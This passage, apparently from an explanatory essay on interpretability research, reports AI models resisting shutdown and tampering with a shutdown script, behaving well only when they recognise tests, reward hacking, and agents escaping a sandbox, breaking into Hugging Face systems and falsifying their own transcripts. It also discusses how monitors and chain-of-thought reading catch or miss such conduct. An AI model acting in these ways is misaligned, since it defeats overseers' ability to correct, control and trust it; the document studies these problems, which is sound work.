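The agent didn't always make good use of the autoencoder's output. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced directions about programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A human expert might have done better. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. Still, sparse autoencoders were supposed to suit this kind of task, and methods that took fewer resources outperformed them.

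### A model that avoided shutdown

Nanda's team also investigated an apparent case of self-preservation, without needing to look at activations. In a demonstration by the research group Palisade, a model worked through easy maths problems until it received a message that asking for the next one would shut it down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, occasionally even after being instructed to allow it. Nanda thought this might be a real danger.

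His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan began by reading the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. When the model failed to comply, it usually reasoned that it still had to finish its task, or at least save its work. He then varied the instructions to see whether this explained the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) gives these results, each from 1,000 runs:

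| Instructions | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including attempts to save answers or submit them early, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Some failures in the second row did involve tampering, such as trying to remove the shutdown script's permission to run. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions.

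The researchers concluded that the models had been trying to follow conflicting instructions. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have revealed it. They could still have a weak preference for survival, since even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Gemini may also have realised that the threat was artificial. In 89% of the runs where it disobeyed the advance instruction, it mentioned in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

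Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own, which suggests behaviour in this test depends heavily on small differences in phrasing.

One commenter thought that "ambiguous instructions" missed the point, because a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what safety researchers have long feared, and the same reasoning applies to almost any task. Developers can forbid it in one prompt, but they can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter answered that trying to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency. They disagree about whether trying to finish tasks will lead to general self-preservation as models get more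 training on long tasks, which can't be settled by changing the instructions for a few maths problems.

In more recent University of California research, reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models, also for unclear reasons. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour in their training data, or might have a broader aversion to harming other agents.

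### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Experiments that change a model's internals can be just as ambiguous. David Bau's research group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome. The edit seemed to have changed both the fact and what follows from it.

Nanda compared the model's memory to a database. The edit might have replaced the "Paris" record with a "Rome" one, or it might have left the "Paris" record in place and added something like ten "Rome" records that outweighed it. Either would explain the train directions, but only the second would be likely to affect an unrelated question. Later work found that after a remark about loving the Eiffel Tower, the model could answer that Barack Obama was born in Rome.

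This matters if developers want a model to forget something dangerous. If they have only suppressed the knowledge, an attacker just has to undo the suppression, which Nanda thinks is much easier than teaching the model again from scratch. He had misjudged evidence himself. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, he thought he had strong support for his account of how a small model worked, but follow-up research showed that parts of it were wrong.

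Experiences like these made him prefer practical tests. If a team with a new tool finds hidden goals faster than teams without it, the tool is useful even if the team's explanation misses some detail.

### What practical tests say about full understanding

Practical tests are good for comparing tools but less useful for judging whether anyone could come close to understanding a whole model. If Marks is right that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might lose to a linear probe, such a loss is weak evidence against the ambitious goal. Absorption and lost information are more relevant because they show that current autoencoders fall well short of a complete inventory of concepts, though not that every future method will. Smith and colleagues wrote that it was extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and the Matryoshka design has already reduced one of the flaws about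 tenfold.

Nanda's forecast depends on these tests and on his view that a method which will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now. Marks agrees to some extent. He expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions of it will be useful already. More optimistic researchers could answer that sparse autoencoders might match probes one year and far surpass them the next. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this position was "kind of unfalsifiable" but could be true.

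## What has happened since the forecast

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had reorganised its work around his lower expectations. On 1 December, he and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that they had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks and had cut back their research on sparse autoencoders. They now chose problems that seemed important for making AGI go well and used whatever methods worked, even ones that didn't show how a model computes its answers.

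### How the team works now

The team thought it had lost time in 2024 by judging sparse autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt activations. Nanda and his colleagues had learned far more from practical tasks, and they recommended the following procedure:

1. Pick a goal that would clearly help, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests.
2. Find a task on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. In this case, researchers could take a model that already behaves differently during tests and try to remove the difference.
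3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought. Develop new methods only when those fail.
4. Put a time limit on open-ended exploration, ideally about two weeks. If no task has confirmed the insight by then, extend the deadline once at most, or move on.

A task can be a poor proxy for the goal. The team's example was a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

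The main example came from Anthropic, where a five-person team under Jack Lindsey helped check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Lindsey's team dealt with this by *steering*, or changing a model's activations while it runs. They compared the activations from a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. A single pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's team was working on autoencoders in 2024 and would have predicted then that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

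The 8% is a rough figure. The real rate could be higher, because steering removed only part of the model's awareness that it was being tested. It could also be lower if the steering direction partly represented misbehaviour as well as tests, though Nanda's team thought this unlikely. Still, the result was a good reason not to trust the 0%, and it fits Nanda's view that finding misbehaviour is easier than ruling it out.

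Nanda and his colleagues also stopped believing that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, which had been part of the old case for interpretability. They concluded from experience that both kinds of method are sometimes useful and sometimes wrong.

### Objections to giving up the larger goal

The team answered the objection that they were just giving up with "Maybe?" and conceded that, strictly speaking, they were giving up on complete reverse engineering. They couldn't rule out that it would work with more time, and they disagreed among themselves about how much open-ended science to do. They claimed that most researchers joining the field would do more good by working on practical problems.

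Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. He had made a similar point about new science in 2023. He wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He thought engineering without such understanding could reduce risk, but only if people got lucky.

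Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. He thought that methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring could prevent a catastrophe, though they might not let people "know that we've solved misalignment in advance". Shah was defending the new strategy, but he also accepted the loss that Nanda had forecast, since a developer following this approach might have a safe system and be unable to prove it.

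Four days after the team's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compared studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer watch the program run, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because AGI will probably look very different from current models.

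His main evidence was that explanations were getting simpler. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model did one simple language task, and their explanation left out the layers of neurons. Gao and his colleagues could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they had trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, so their results aren't directly comparable with explanations of ordinary models. He proposed an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as the next milestone.

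On balance, Gao's account of the field's standards supports Nanda's view. Gao wrote that every existing technique scored "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers could think of, which he took to mean that there was plenty of room to measure progress. He also acknowledged that full understanding might be impossible.

One commenter argued that an AI system contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant part wouldn't solve the problem, the commenter said, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the system changes the answer. The commenter also asked why anyone would call it ambitious to aim only for more reliable answers than other methods give.

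Another commenter defended the ambitious approach on different grounds. Practical methods usually find a warning signal and then act on it. The resulting model produces less of the signal, perhaps because it has learned to hide the problem. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause. This commenter thought a research programme is promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. By that standard, it is far too early to say that the ambitious approach has failed.

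### Anthropic's change of direction

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says the team had historically focused on fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

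Another reason Lindsey gave was that people increasingly needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team also worried that the usual method, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, would become less effective as models did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

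Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

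Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents using the tool also beat the alternatives on an automated test in which they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. This result is better than what sparse autoencoders achieved in AuditBench, and it suggests that methods that read activations can still improve a lot.

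But a plausible description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noted that the training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or even readable, so they checked their main examples with other methods. The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement.

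Anthropic judges that its activation monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still catch problems that other checks miss, which is close to the role Nanda had expected interpretability to play. Anthropic has about a year left to reach Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

The change at Anthropic doesn't independently confirm Nanda's forecast. Lindsey had commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post, and his small team was already working in much the same way in 2025. A laboratory can also drop an achievable research goal because other work is more urgent.

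Other companies are building practical monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Nanda's team listed monitoring that takes little compute and protection against misuse as good applications for probes. All of these monitors look for specific problems and are not meant to certify that a model is safe.

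### How long chains of thought will stay useful

In July 2025 Nanda guessed that reading a model's chain of thought would stay valuable for perhaps one to three years, or until sometime between July 2026 and July 2028.

A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can read them too, which is why chains of thought are informative. Monitoring them stops working if models can do more of the reasoning before they write anything, or if developers let them reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Nanda's team considered it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers, but thought it was too early to study this productively because nobody knew what such models would look like.

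A serious incident in July 2026 tested the estimate just as the period it covers began. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running at the time, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

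OpenAI was reconstructing events for which it was responsible, but its conclusion is good evidence that the written reasoning contained a usable warning. The investigation also found a weakness in the transcripts as evidence. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 of them. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

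Nobody seems to have read the activations of the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators couldn't even send the model new questions. Interpretability wasn't part of the response, so the incident is little evidence of whether it would have helped.

Newer models are harder to monitor. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to write down a dangerous plan, though it won't necessarily hide one.

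Nanda's estimate looks reasonable so far. Chains of thought were still valuable after one year, and they have started to lose value within the period he gave. But they could remain useful well beyond July 2028, because a monitor that misses half of all dangerous cases may still be worth running.

The decline of readable chains of thought makes interpretability more necessary. If reading them stops offering the easier gains that Nanda saw in 2025, developers may have to depend more on interpretability-based monitors that Anthropic doesn't yet trust as a main defence.

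### Goodfire's evidence that neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the most direct challenge to Nanda's pessimism, which he had once shared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, they can study a model's neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders.

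Cammarata began with InceptionV1, an early image model that had supplied some of the field's best-known evidence. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had taken this as a sign of superposition. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share.

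Cammarata also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. They did not mix unrelated concepts, as they should have if lack of room caused superposition.

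Cammarata gave preliminary figures for a language model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counted each sign separately as a *pole*. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, leaving around 2–4% not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata warned that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations researchers include and on what they count as one job.

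Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts for each word. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts, the model's error measure rose by only 2.9%.

AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do, and the researchers tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the hardest test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of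 the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

Researchers elsewhere have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron made "John" a more likely answer. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

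Larger models may still be harder to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its error measure to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many for each token, which would leave someone trying to follow its computation with much more to read.

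Other researchers were unconvinced by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how the billions of connections between them produce a model's behaviour.

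### Whether readable neurons could rule out deception

In December 2025, Nanda's team gave superposition as one reason for pessimism, and Goodfire's results weaken that reason. If neurons are readable, researchers can also avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces when it rebuilds activations. Some of the team's other reasons still apply. When researchers switch off one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Models also increasingly work through long series of steps, using tools and responding to the results, so the explanation for an action may be spread over thousands of words.

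The unexplained part is also large in absolute terms. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2–4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The 2.9% rise in error is an average, so Nanda's objection to average scores applies to it too.

Even a complete list of what every neuron does might not reveal whether a model is lying. Suppose a model uses one group of neurons to represent what the user believes, another for the true answer and a third for a confident tone. It would need all three to correct a user's mistake honestly, but it could also use them to exploit the mistake. To tell which it was doing, researchers would have to trace how the neurons work together in that case, and then find a way to do so across all the situations the model might face.

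AI agents could do much of that tracing. They already wrote Goodfire's neuron descriptions. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's update, mentions early progress in using agents to locate components linked to alignment problems. Large-scale research by AI was the main exception to Nanda's forecast. A useful first test would be to give investigators neuron descriptions for models with planted deception and see whether they find the deception more often than investigators who can only talk to the models.
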